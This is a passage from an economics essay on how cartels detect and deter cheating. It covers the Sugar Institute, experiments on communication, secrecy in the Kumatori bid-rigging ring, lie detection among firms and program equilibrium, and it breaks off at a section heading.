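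Members still found ways to cheat. Spreckels overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours free for certain customers. Checking only Spreckels's sugar prices would have missed this discount.

The Institute investigated suspected cheating before anyone retaliated. Its investigators once found an invoice that seemed to show Godchaux, a refiner, selling to a broker with whom members had agreed not to deal. Placé examined it and concluded that it only reflected how Godchaux kept its books. He still expected the broker to sell the sugar eventually, but the Institute told its members that the accusation had been a mistake. Such inquiries reduced false alarms and so let the refiners avoid some pointless price wars of the kind in Green and Porter's model.

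Other disputes were about what the rules meant. American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of giving customers a secret discount by loading their barges for free. Both companies quoted prices "free on board". American argued that the term covered only bringing the sugar within reach of the ship's lifting gear, while Federal took it to include loading. A perfect record of what Federal had done would not have settled the dispute.

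When the Institute found cheating, the refiner usually confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If the cheating continued, the others typically copied it. When one refiner charged less for rail transport than the rules allowed, for example, the others cut their rail charges to match. Only in the South, where refiners broke many rules at once, did members threaten to abandon the whole code. The refiners therefore tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms, whereas firms in Green and Porter's model accept punishing innocent firms to deter cheating. The Institute's system lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court outlawed most of its practices.

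### Experiments with talk

Real cartels choose whether to communicate, so it's hard to tell how much communication helps them. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, measured the effect with 346 students, who each played up to 20 rounds of a pricing game with a new partner every time.

Each round had two periods. In the first, each player earned 60 if both chose the high price, but a player could earn 114 by undercutting with a medium price. In the second, each earned 120 if both chose high and only 30 if both chose low. A player earned 180 by colluding in both periods, but 144 by undercutting in the first if both then chose low in the second. A threat to respond to undercutting with a low price therefore made collusion worthwhile, provided the other player believed it.

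The students could not communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. The rules then changed for most of them.

| Communication from round 11 | High price in the first period |
|---|---|
| None | Continued to decline |
| Set messages proposing prices for the first period | Rose at first, then almost disappeared by round 20 |
| Set messages that could also include a response to cheating | Rose at first, then fell to 12% by round 20 |
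| Free chat before the first period | Rose sharply, dipped, then recovered to 72% by round 20 |
| Free chat before each period | Higher still, with no decline |

Students who sent a credible threat to punish cheating were an estimated 40% less likely to cheat, and those who received one were 26% less likely. Promising to be trustworthy reduced the sender's cheating by 19% but had no clear effect on the other player. The students chose what to write, so those who made threats may have differed from the rest in other ways.

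When players could chat before each period, the results contradicted the theory, which predicts that collusion should fail. After one player cheats, both would earn more in the second period by agreeing not to punish the cheating, and if they expect to do so, the threat of punishment isn't credible. Some players did avoid financial punishment by agreeing to this, but many victims used the chat to rebuke the cheats, which seems to have been an effective punishment too.

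The chat helped the students agree on a plan and on what would happen to anyone who broke it. It cannot have helped them detect cheating, because they could all see their partner's price after each period. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) makes a more direct comparison. Firms raised prices only slightly when they could exchange verifiable information about their past conduct, but substantially when they could send unverifiable messages about what they would do next. Verified reports may therefore add little if the firms cannot also discuss their plans.

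In an experiment by Andres, communication raised prices only when firms were very explicit about how the cartel would behave, and it had no effect if a firm expressly distanced itself from the discussion.

How much talking helps firms collude seems to depend on how many firms there are. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of various sizes compete on price. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, but most in medium-sized ones, and groups continued to collude after they could no longer talk. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports an experiment in which groups of two, four or six firms chose quantities rather than prices. The benefit of talking rose with the number of firms. Pairs gained least because they often managed to collude without it.

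### What cheap verification would replace

Outside auditors would be the easiest to replace. A cartel that could check its members' sales cheaply and completely would have fewer witnesses, and with such a check Ajinomoto could not have hidden its 3,500 tons. Members would also no longer need the threat that low reported sales might end the cartel, a threat that cost the two firms in the example a fifth of their gains.

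Cartels could also drop some expensive rules. Large sugar buyers in Buffalo preferred barge deliveries to rail and asked for them even at the higher rail rate. The Institute refused because it feared refiners would use barge deliveries to hide discounts. If the refiners could have verified every payment, they would have had less reason to turn down a harmless request.

Cartel members would probably still pay each other even if they could verify reported sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, these payments discourage price cuts, and honest reports only ensure that firms pay the right amount. If members could also verify prices, they would have less need for payments to prevent cheating, but could still use them to compensate a member that had a bad year. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up.

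Meetings would still be useful. Verification could have shown whether Federal had loaded the barges, but the refiners would still have had to decide whether loading them counted as a discount. They also used meetings to close loopholes and to warn one another of changes that might otherwise have looked like cheating.

### Entry and disputes over shares

Verification would help cartels least with entry by outsiders and disputes over terms, which end more cartels than cheating does. Levenstein and Suslow attribute many price wars to bargaining over how to adapt an agreement to changing conditions, and find that cartels with a flexible organisation are more likely to survive.

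The Sugar Institute had both problems. Before it was founded, imports supplied less than 0.5% of the refined sugar that Americans consumed. That share rose to 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. Honest reports from the members could not have stopped this. In August 1929 American proposed fixed market shares that would have reduced every refiner's share except its own. The plan was not adopted, and the other refiners could see that it favored American without any better information.

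Verification could help with some bargaining problems. If a firm asks for a larger quota because its costs have fallen, proof of its costs would show whether the cartel would gain by agreeing. But the other members would still have to decide how much of the extra profit they should get in return for selling less.

The evidence on why cartels end may also understate the importance of cheating. Cheating may seldom destroy cartels because most already work hard to detect it. If so, easy verification would mainly help firms that can't yet monitor one another well enough to form a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow also note that researchers have struggled to tell whether a price war marks the end of a cartel or is the punishment that keeps it going. Samples of cartels are also rarely representative. American or European authorities had convicted all 72 cartels that Suslow and Levenstein studied, so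 the sample leaves out any cartel that monitored its members well and was never discovered.

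## Secrecy inside cartels: when more information makes collusion harder

The records that cartel members exchange to catch cheats can also help a member plan to cheat. A sales report that proves a firm kept to its quota may also show rivals that the firm's territory is booming. Some cartels have hidden such figures from their own members. In the 1990s, producers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around at their meetings in Italy. Each company secretly entered its sales and the group saw only the sum, so each could work out its own market share but not the others'.

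These producers were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it probably doesn't explain their secrecy. Sugaya and Wolitzky offer another explanation. More information helps cartel members detect cheating and adjust their prices to market conditions, but it also helps a member that wants to cheat choose when, where and at what price to do so.

### Ice cream and umbrellas

An old example, with invented numbers added, shows the third effect on its own. Two sellers must each fill a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before going to a park. Ice cream sells only on sunny days and umbrellas only on rainy ones, and both kinds of day are equally common. If only one seller has the right goods, that seller earns 100. If both have them, they compete on price and earn 30 each.

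Without a weather forecast, one vendor can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas. Each then earns 100 on half the days, or 50 on average. Neither wants to switch, because if both brought the same goods, each would earn 30 on half the days, or 15 on average.

Now suppose both sellers hear a reliable forecast. On a sunny morning, the umbrella seller can expect to earn nothing from umbrellas, but 30 by switching to ice cream. The ice cream seller faces the same choice when it rains. Both therefore always bring the goods in demand, and each earns 30 a day instead of 50.

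Sellers who meet every day could still agree to specialise, but the umbrella seller would have to give up 30 on a sunny day to protect an average gain of 20 on each later day, which requires a daily δ of at least 0.6. Without the forecast, specialising works even if they never meet again.

### Dividing up territories

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model is about cartels that divide up territories or customers. Under what they call the home-market principle, each firm charges the most profitable price in its own territory and stays out of the others. In the cartel in choline chloride, a feed additive, European and North American producers agreed to leave each other's home markets.

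In the model, each firm can supply its home territory more cheaply than its rivals can, and costs and demand change over time. A firm always notices if a rival tries to sell in its territory, so it doesn't need sales reports to detect cheating. To set the best price at home, it needs to know only its own costs and local demand. The firms also know one another's costs, so they can punish a cheat by offering to supply the cheat's customers at the cheat's own cost, which leaves the cheat with no profit.

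These assumptions remove the first two benefits of information and leave only the third effect. At any given level of information, the firms will stay out of one another's territories only if δ reaches some minimum. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that more accurate information about rivals' prices and sales never lowers this minimum, and raises it under some further technical conditions.

The proof depends on the agreement having to hold even when cheating is most tempting. Better information makes a firm's beliefs about demand in other territories more extreme. A firm that learns demand elsewhere is low stays in its home market, as it would have done anyway, but one that learns demand is high expects more profit from cheating than it ever would have with less information. A cheat's future losses depend only on its home market, which it already understands, so the extra information increases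 the temptation without increasing the deterrent.

### An example with two territories

Suppose firms A and B each have ten home customers, who each buy one unit a month. A unit costs $4 to supply at home and $6 to supply in the other firm's territory. Customers will pay up to $12 in a strong month and $8 in a weak one, and the two are equally likely. The local firm charges the full amount, so each firm makes an average profit of $60 a month.

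If A knows that B's market is strong, it can charge slightly less than $12 there and earn almost $60. If A doesn't know, its best plan is to charge the same price, but it wins the customers only if the market is strong that month, so it expects to earn about $30. In either case, if B notices, A loses its own $60 a month from then on.

| Lowest δ that keeps A at home | B notices every attempt to sell in its territory | B notices only if it loses customers |
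|---|---|---|
| **A knows B's demand** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **A does not know B's demand** | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Hiding B's demand from A helps the cartel only if B can detect failed attempts to cheat. Otherwise, an uninformed A can offer its goods in B's market every month. If the month is weak, A sells nothing, B doesn't notice, and A can try again. Better detection helps only if A doesn't know B's demand. An informed A enters only when it is sure to win customers, and B notices that even without better detection.

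Sugaya and Wolitzky have a similar example in which better monitoring exposes more cheating but also reveals more about demand. To sustain collusion, the firms need as much patience with perfect monitoring as with none, and less with an intermediate level. When demand changes more slowly, the firms do better with less monitoring, because a cheating firm can still use old demand figures.

This is consistent with Kandori's result, which relies on members being able to ignore part of a public signal. In the home-market model, a member who cheats can use last month's sales to predict this month's demand, even if the cartel has agreed to ignore those sales.

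Secrecy can help a cartel even when demand and costs never change. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a firm that switches between a high price and a low one that makes its territory unattractive to a rival. An intermediary tells the firm when to charge each price but doesn't tell the rival. The rival would enter if it knew the price was about to be high, but stays out if the chance of a high price is only 50%. Their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

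### Cartels that hid their members' figures

Several cartels in the European Commission's records shared totals but kept individual figures private. Four plasterboard producers sent their sales figures each quarter to an independent consultant, who returned only the sum. A consulting firm did the same for producers of low-density polyethylene, a plastic.

Makers of copper plumbing tubes shared less detail with each other as their cartel's methods became more sophisticated. Between 1988 and 2001, five to nine firms with about 65–80% of the European market ran the cartel. It protected the main producers' home markets, and a "market leader" in each country decided on price changes. At first, one person compiled a spreadsheet of every producer's deliveries by country. From 1998, the World Bureau of Metal Statistics collected the figures and gave the firms only totals.

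Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that these firms could easily detect entry into their territories, because each country required its own certification label on the tubes. But the evidence for this ends in 1995, three years before the switch to totals, so it's unclear how easy detection was once the cartel became more secretive.

A total conceals the most when demand rises in some territories and falls in others, because it doesn't show where demand is strong. A total also makes a cheating firm harder to identify, but this matters less to a cartel that divides up territories, since a firm that loses a customer can usually find out which firm won it.

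The evidence that secrecy and divided territories go together is weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals (all but polyethylene) also seem to have divided up markets, compared with 10 of the 20 others in the same survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant. The choline chloride cartel is a counterexample, because its producers divided up the world but exchanged detailed figures, including sales to individual customers.

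Another, simpler explanation is that firms may be more willing to hand over their figures if rivals won't see them. They may still lie, however. Gyproc, a plasterboard producer, said its competitors had sometimes given the consultant false figures.

### The hidden bid at Kumatori

Court records from the Japanese town of Kumatori provide more direct evidence of a cartel's motives. The town awarded building contracts to the lowest bidder, and local contractors secretly took turns winning. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2024), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied the court rulings and the bids in 63 auctions.

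In August 2006 the ring bid for a contract to rebuild a public housing complex called Obara Residences. The town's reserve price, the most it was willing to pay, was 657 million yen, about 17 times the average for the other auctions. It was Imakatsu Construction's turn to win, but any of the other four bidders could have made a large profit by undercutting it.

Imakatsu's owner, who also ran the contractors' association, had the project plans collected from the other bidders right after the town's briefing so that they could not estimate their costs. The association's vice-director usually told members what to bid two days before an auction. This time he waited until the day of the auction to show each of the four other bidders a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen, and he did not reveal Imakatsu's bid.

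Imakatsu won with a bid of 630 million yen, while the others bid between 705 and 723 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the reserve price, compared with an average of 0.93% in the other auctions. According to the court, the organisers had set the losing bids above 700 million to make Imakatsu's bid hard to guess.

### How an unpredictable bid deters cheating

Suppose two firms with no costs take turns winning contracts, and the firm whose turn it is to lose values its future membership in the cartel at 100. If that firm knows the winning bid, the bid can't exceed 100, because the firm would gain more by undercutting a higher bid than it would lose by leaving the cartel.

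Suppose instead that the winner chooses its bid at random and keeps it secret. If δ is 0.9, for example, bids can go up to 190, provided the town is willing to pay that much. The cartel sets the odds of each bid so that a cheat that bids b has at most a 100/b chance of winning. A cheat that bids 125 then has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects to earn 100, which is no more than it loses by leaving the cartel. With these odds, the winning bid averages about 164 instead of 100.

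The designated winner also has a reason to cheat, since it knows the level of the losing bids and could raise its own bid to just below them. The upper limit of 190 makes this unprofitable as long as someone can check that the winner bid the amount it was given. In the model, an intermediary checks the bid. Kawai and colleagues also describe a method for three or more firms that needs no intermediary. Two losers each send the winner a secret random number, and the two numbers together determine its bid. After the auction, the losers reveal their numbers so that everyone can check the result.

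Kawai and colleagues fitted a nine-firm version of their model to the Kumatori data and estimated that random, secret bids could raise the cartel's expected profits by about 56%. If everyone had known the winning bid, Imakatsu could safely have bid at most about 545 million yen for Obara Residences, well below the 630 million it actually bid. In the model, secrecy has no benefit for contracts with a reserve price below about 330 million yen, which fits the narrow gaps between bids in the other auctions. But the researchers assumed a 25% profit margin for their estimate, and only one auction in the data was large enough for secrecy to matter.

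Secrecy worked because Kumatori published every bid after each auction. A member that undercut the agreed losing bids but still failed to win would have revealed its cheating and gained nothing. If the town had published only the winning bid, a failed cheat would have gone unnoticed (bottom right of the table), and Kawai and colleagues show that random bids would no longer have helped the ring. Stigler worried that public bids would expose successful price-cutting, but they can also expose failed attempts.

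### Hiding the best months

Secrecy can also help firms that compete for the same customers to collude. Suppose two firms split a total profit of 100 in weak months and 300 in strong ones, and both kinds of month are equally common. If the firms know that a month is strong, a firm that cheats gains an extra 150 that month and loses an average of 100 in each later month, so collusion requires a δ of at least 0.6. If they don't know, cheating gains only 100 on average, and a δ of 0.5 is enough.

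Less patient firms that know the level of demand have to lower their prices in strong months to make cheating less tempting. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that an intermediary that sees demand can raise these firms' profits by withholding some of that information. In the paper's basic model, the most profitable policy is to reveal demand exactly up to a certain level and, above that level, to reveal only that it is high. The firms then charge the same price whenever demand is high. Prices are never lower than under full disclosure, and are sometimes higher.

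Sugaya and Wolitzky compare this intermediary to RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly using their competitors' confidential data. RealPage doesn't show landlords this data. Its stated reason seems to be legal risk, and Sugaya and Wolitzky found no direct evidence that it withholds the data to stop landlords from undercutting competitors. They cite an estimate by Calder-Wang and Kim that landlords who adopted the software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years. This is broadly what Sugaya and Wolitzky's model predicts, but it isn't a direct test.

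### When full openness is better

The case for secrecy depends on the type of competition. Sugaya and Wolitzky have separately found that full transparency is best for a cartel whose members choose how much to produce, or set prices for products that are not perfect substitutes, if demand falls in a straight line as prices rise. The 2026 model also favours full disclosure for such differentiated products. With identical products, the most that firms can earn in a month without provoking cheating does not depend on demand. With differentiated products, this limit rises with demand, and hiding demand lowers the firms' profits on balance.

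Openness also works better when firms are patient. Firms that value the future enough to resist cheating even in the best months lose nothing by knowing about demand, and they can use the knowledge to set more profitable prices. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) likewise finds that full disclosure is best above a certain discount factor.

Many real firms may be that patient. A monthly δ of 0.99 is well above both thresholds in the table, 0.33 and 0.50. Secrecy matters more in large cartels, where a cheat can enter many territories at once. With ten firms and ten territories, the required δ would be 0.82 if demand were hidden. It would be 0.90 if demand were visible, because the agreement would have to survive a month in which a firm could see that all nine other territories were strong. Secrecy also matters when one contract is far larger than usual, as at Kumatori.

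A cartel also can't benefit much from hiding information if it has no other way to detect cheating. Danish concrete producers had been giving secret discounts before the government published their prices. Publication probably helped them detect cheating more than it helped any of them cheat.

### Checking compliance and nothing else

These results suggest that the best check for many cartels would establish whether each member had kept to the agreement and reveal nothing else. For example, an auditor could examine all of a firm's invoices and report only whether it had sold outside its territory or below the agreed price. In the two-territory example, the cartel could then survive with a δ as low as 0.33, but it would need at least 0.50 if the books were fully open.

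A report that a member had complied would not meet all of a cartel's needs. If the best price in one territory depended on conditions in another, the firms would also need someone to combine their data and recommend prices. Members could also still disagree about what counts as compliance, as in the Sugar Institute's dispute over loading barges.

A narrow check could also make cartels harder to recognise. Wolitzky explains in MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work* that firms accused of price-fixing can argue that they shared too little information to have colluded. Cartel members who exchanged only proof of compliance could truthfully say that they had shared no sales figures.

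## Verified intentions: what a reliable lie detector would establish

An auditor can confirm that a cartel member kept its price high last month, but the other members also want to know what it will do next month. With a reliable lie detector, they could check what it plans to do. Even firms that will never deal with each other again might be able to collude, because a firm that planned to cheat could lose the benefits of collusion before it could act.

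### Cooperation in a single round

Suppose the two firms in the example meet only once. Each privately plans its price, then gets a reading of the other's plan. If B recognises a plan to cheat, it cuts its own price too. Let p be the chance that B does so. A earns 50 by being honest. If A plans to cheat, it earns 100 when B misses the plan and 0 when B recognises it, which averages 100(1 − p). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

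p ≥ (100 − 50)/(100 − 0) = 1/2

Neither firm has to care about the future. The same formula gives the lowest δ that sustains collusion when firms meet repeatedly and always discover cheating afterwards, so readable plans can take the place of patience. Firms can also collude with a little of each. If p is 1/4, and a recognised plan starts the same permanent price war as actual cheating, firms that meet every month need a δ of only 1/3.

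B may also misread an honest plan. If this happens with probability f, B cuts its price while A keeps its own high, and A loses 10. Honesty then earns A an average of 50 − 60f, so the condition becomes

p ≥ 0.5 + 0.6f

If f is 0.1, p must be at least 0.56. The formula leaves out A's own mistakes about B, which would lower the threshold a little.

These false alarms cost much less than the ones that set off permanent price wars. When f is 0.1, two honest firms earn about 48.6 each on average, only 3% less than they would without mistakes. In the repeated example, the same false alarm rate cost patient firms almost half the value of membership.

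### Players who can partly read each other

The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar idea to argue that rational people keep their promises. As Parfit (2001) summarises the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, people who would break a promise whenever it benefited them would do best if they could hide this, but they are too "translucent" to hide it reliably. Others would sometimes see their true intentions and exclude them from useful agreements, so they would do better to be trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate publicly before they act.

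*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each must discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose suing gains a firm $1 million and being sued costs it $20 million. If each firm expects the other to respond to a leaked plan by suing, a leak probability of just over 5% is enough to deter both. The two-firm cartel needs a much higher probability to deter cheating, because cheating is so profitable there. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

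Some signs of dishonesty are involuntary. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can embarrass a liar, but a reputation for blushing is valuable to anyone who needs to be trusted. The weakness of this theory is that cheats would benefit from learning to fake the signs of honesty. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's and has the same problems.

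*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) shows that an honest party must recognise cheats often enough to make up for the times when a cheat exploits it. Everyone must also know how well everyone else can detect cheats, because a secret detector would protect the firm that had it without deterring anyone from cheating.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, also account for a player's doubts about the other side. In the two-firm example, suppose A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B is honest. Without false alarms, p must be at least 0.6 for A to prefer honesty, because B may cheat while A keeps its price high. If A thinks the chance is below one in six, it won't keep its price high even if intentions can be read perfectly.

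Adding firms to a cartel makes a plan to cheat more likely to be recognised, but it also makes it less likely that every rival is honest. If each rival has an independent chance p of recognising the plan, and one recognition is enough to start a price war, the required p falls from 0.5 with two firms to 0.33 with five and 0.23 with ten. This assumes each firm is sure that the others are honest. If each of nine rivals is only 90% likely to be honest, the chance that all of them are is 39%. Capraro and Halpern find that for any fixed level of doubt, price cooperation fails once there are enough firms.

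### A sincere plan can change

These calculations assume that firms carry out the plans the detector reads. The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned this kind of assumption in 1983 with a puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and you receive the money in the morning, before you would drink the toxin. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Since you know this in advance, it's hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

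Firm A has the same difficulty, since it can still cut its price after the test. It fails if it expects to do so, but otherwise it can pass sincerely and change its mind an hour later. Parfit raises a similar objection to Gauthier, arguing that being trustworthy may be in people's interests while they negotiate, but that if they can later break a promise quickly and secretly, they would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

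If firm B tests firm A's intentions, the test has to come late enough that A can no longer change its plan, but early enough that B can still respond. The same must be true when A tests B. Both tests cannot meet this requirement, because each firm would have to make its final decision after the other. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that it is unclear what "intending" an action means if a leak can lead players to revise their plans and the revisions can leak too. They avoid the problem by modelling only what each player believes would happen if it changed its plan.

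Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky that shows how much timing could matter. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, compared with 63% when they didn't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people who don't know may worry that the other player will sense a plan to defect and respond, which a player whose choice is already known can't do.

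An intermediary could solve the timing problem by collecting both firms' prices in sealed envelopes and putting them into effect only if both firms passed the test. But the firms would give up control of their prices, so the arrangement would be a verified commitment.

A sincere intention is enough to sustain an agreement when nobody gains by changing their mind. Suppose a firm that cut its price alone earned 40 instead of 100. Each firm would prefer to keep its price high as long as the other did, and would cut only if it feared the other was about to. Proof that the other planned to keep its price high would remove that fear. Two states are in this position if both would rather stay disarmed but each suspects the other of arming.

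Honesty is in each patient cartel member's interest as long as the others are honest too. Members could use a lie detector to ask about a rival's circumstances as well as its plans. For example, knowing that a rival was short of cash or about to leave the market would help the others judge how long its good intentions would last.

### Ignorant envoys and self-deception

In April 1961, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, denied that his country had taken part in an air raid on Cuba. He held up a photograph of a bomber and said that its pilot had defected from the Cuban air force. The Central Intelligence Agency had staged the defection, but Stevenson believed the story, so he would have passed a perfect lie detector test.

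A firm can also send a representative who knows nothing about its plans. Suppose three of its 30 managers know that it intends to cheat. If its rivals question five managers at random, even a perfect detector has only a 43% chance of exposing the plan, which is below the threshold of 1/2. If they question ten, the chance rises to 72%. They could instead question whoever sets the prices, but the firm could give that job to someone else after the test.

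Lie detectors could help firms learn what their own staff are doing. Friedman notes that large organisations lose information because workers and employers tell each other what they want the other to believe. If a firm's head office could test its sales staff, it could find out whether they were giving secret discounts before assuring rivals that they weren't. Friedman expects lie detectors to make dealings within and between firms more efficient, and so can't predict whether firms would grow or shrink.

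Self-deception is harder to prevent, and a lie detector would encourage it. A manager who wants to cut prices may persuade himself that a rival cut first, then sincerely describe his own cut as retaliation.

Friedman suggests that historical beliefs about oaths offer some evidence of what a lie detector would do. The Comanche, for example, believed that anyone who lied after swearing a certain kind of oath would die. Readers of Friedman's blog pointed out that a liar who did not fear the oath would become more convincing by surviving it, and that an unsure witness who survived might become more confident in a mistaken memory. A trusted lie detector could likewise add credibility to the people who were best at fooling it or at deceiving themselves.

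### What a refusal reveals

A firm that refuses to take an available test may look guilty. Grossman and Milgrom each explained in 1981 how such suspicion can force almost everyone to reveal what they know.

Suppose a cartel member has secretly discounted 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of its sales, with each figure equally likely, and a test can prove which. Its rival retaliates by discounting the same share of its own sales as it believes the member has discounted. Without a test, the rival assumes the average, 10%, so a member that has given no discounts will take the test to avoid retaliation. A refusal then rules out 0%, which raises the average of the remaining figures to 12.5%, so a member at 5% will take the test too. The same reasoning applies at 10% and 15%. Only a member at 20% has no reason to take the test, so the rival can infer that figure from a refusal.

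Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain that this reasoning can fail if the other side has only a few possible responses. Suppose the rival can either start a price war or do nothing, and starts one only if it expects discounts on more than 10% of sales. If members always refuse the test, the rival expects exactly 10% and does nothing. An honest member then gains nothing by taking the test, and a member that discounts 20% of its sales can refuse without raising suspicion.

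Honest parties may also have secrets unrelated to cheating. In the one-round example, a firm earns nothing if its rival treats a refusal as proof of guilt and cuts its price. An honest firm would therefore accept a test with any false alarm rate below 0.83. But it would refuse even a perfect test if its answers would expose a secret worth more than 50. A government asked about its weapons could have such a secret, and a cartel member might fear that its answers would reach the police. A refusal is weaker evidence of cheating when such reasons to refuse are more common.

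A legal right to silence would not fully solve this problem. According to Edge, some legal scholars worry that reliable lie detection would infringe Americans' constitutional protection against self-incrimination. That protection restricts what the government can compel people to say, but it does not stop a rival firm from drawing conclusions when somebody declines to answer.

### When better detection does not help

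People may respond to a better lie detector by lying more often. This is the main result of Ederer and Min's *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, which models a sender who chooses a policy for what to say and a receiver who sometimes detects lies.

Suppose a supplier has 100 batches of a product, 30 of them good. The buyer can't tell which, but accepts the batches the supplier vouches for as long as at least half of them are good. The supplier must announce its policy in advance and stick to it. Without a lie detector, it vouches for the 30 good batches and 30 bad ones.

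Now suppose the buyer has a detector that exposes 40% of lies. The supplier responds by vouching for 50 bad batches. The detector exposes 20 of these, and 30 still get through. If the detector exposes 57% of lies, the supplier vouches for all 70 bad batches, and 30 again get through. The buyer benefits only if the detector exposes more than 57% of lies, because the supplier then has no more bad batches to vouch for. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* also finds that if the sender is less firmly committed to its policy, better detection can make the receiver worse off.

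Balbuzanov (2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Lies and consequences*. When the sender's and receiver's interests partly overlap, even a detector that exposes fewer than half of all lies can make completely honest communication possible. As in a 2018 model by Dziuda and Salas, the sender does not commit to a policy in advance.

The supplier in the example can lie freely because, if exposed, it loses only a sale that it would not have made by telling the truth. A cartel could discourage such lies by treating any exposed lie as cheating and starting a price war. But the price war would also punish honest members whenever the detector mistook a true statement for a lie.

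### How well lie detection works today

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined six studies that tested whether people can tell who is about to cheat them. Students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and predicted each other's choices. Their predictions were only slightly better than chance. The odds that a student would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who did not.

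That is too inaccurate for the two-firm cartel, no matter how readily the firms suspect each other. For example, people with this level of skill who wrongly suspected 25% of honest partners would recognise about 42% of cheats, but the cartel would need them to recognise 65%. Casual contact may reveal even less. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*) had students chat for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance.

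People are also poor at recognising lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

Polygraphs, which measure bodily responses such as sweating and changes in breathing, do better. The National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, concluded that when examiners ask about a specific incident, polygraphs detect lies at rates well above chance but well below perfection. For security screening, it gave the example of a hypothetical polygraph that flags 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people, making it slightly more accurate than the typical result in the studies it reviewed. If 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees were spies, the test would flag eight of them and almost 1,600 innocent colleagues.

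AI systems can look for signs of lying in what people write. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* describes a 2024 experiment in which an algorithm judged whether short written statements were true and was right about 66% of the time. More recent models may do better, though a short statement may contain few clues.

| Detector | Cheats or liars it flags | Honest people it flags | Cheats it would have to flag in the two-firm example |
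|---|---|---|---|
| Students after a conversation, if they suspect 25% of honest partners | 42% | 25% | 65% |
| People judging statements | 47% | 39% | 73% |
| AI judging written statements, if equally accurate for lies and truths | 66% | 34% | 70% |
| The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph | 80% | 16% | 60% |

Only the polygraph is accurate enough, and the table probably overstates its accuracy for intentions. The National Research Council's figures are for people who lie about what they have already done. A plan to cut prices next week may be harder to detect, especially in an executive who has practised for the test.

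A detector with a known error rate also gives firms an excuse to cheat. In the one-round example, B earns 100 instead of 50 when it misreads an honest rival and cuts its price, so it has a reason to claim that it saw signs of guilt. To prevent this, both firms would need to see the same result or have an independent party report it to them. If the detector deterred all cheating, every alarm would be false, as in Green and Porter's model.

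People may also hesitate to use a detector. In the experiment with written statements, only about a third of the participants who were offered the algorithm's prediction asked for it, although the researchers had told them that it was better than humans at spotting lies. One of the researchers suggested that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies. Those who did ask readily accused others when the algorithm predicted a lie.

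Even a fake detector can change behaviour if people believe in it. *The lie deflator* reports experiments in which people could cheat for money, then took a mock polygraph test with randomly chosen results, then had another chance to cheat. In the first study, both those who "passed" and those who "failed" cheated less afterwards, while a control group did not. Capraro and Halpern's model likewise depends only on how readable players think they are. In a cartel that met every month, though, a member who cheated after passing such a test would soon learn that the detector did not work.

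## Verified commitments: agreements between players who can read each other's decision rules

A firm that passes a lie detector test can still change its mind before it sets its price. It could rule this out by handing its pricing to a program it cannot alter and letting its rival read the program first. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program to act for it, and every program can read the others before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

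### Cooperating with a copy

In one program equilibrium of the two-firm example, both firms submit a rule that keeps the price high if the rival submitted an identical program and cuts it otherwise. Each earns 50, and a firm that submitted anything else would earn at most 0.

The rule works because it compares texts and does not depend on what the rival will do. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) show in *A commitment folk theorem* what can go wrong when promises depend on the rival's action. If two players each promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating both fit their promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits both promises.

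### Which outcomes the rules can sustain

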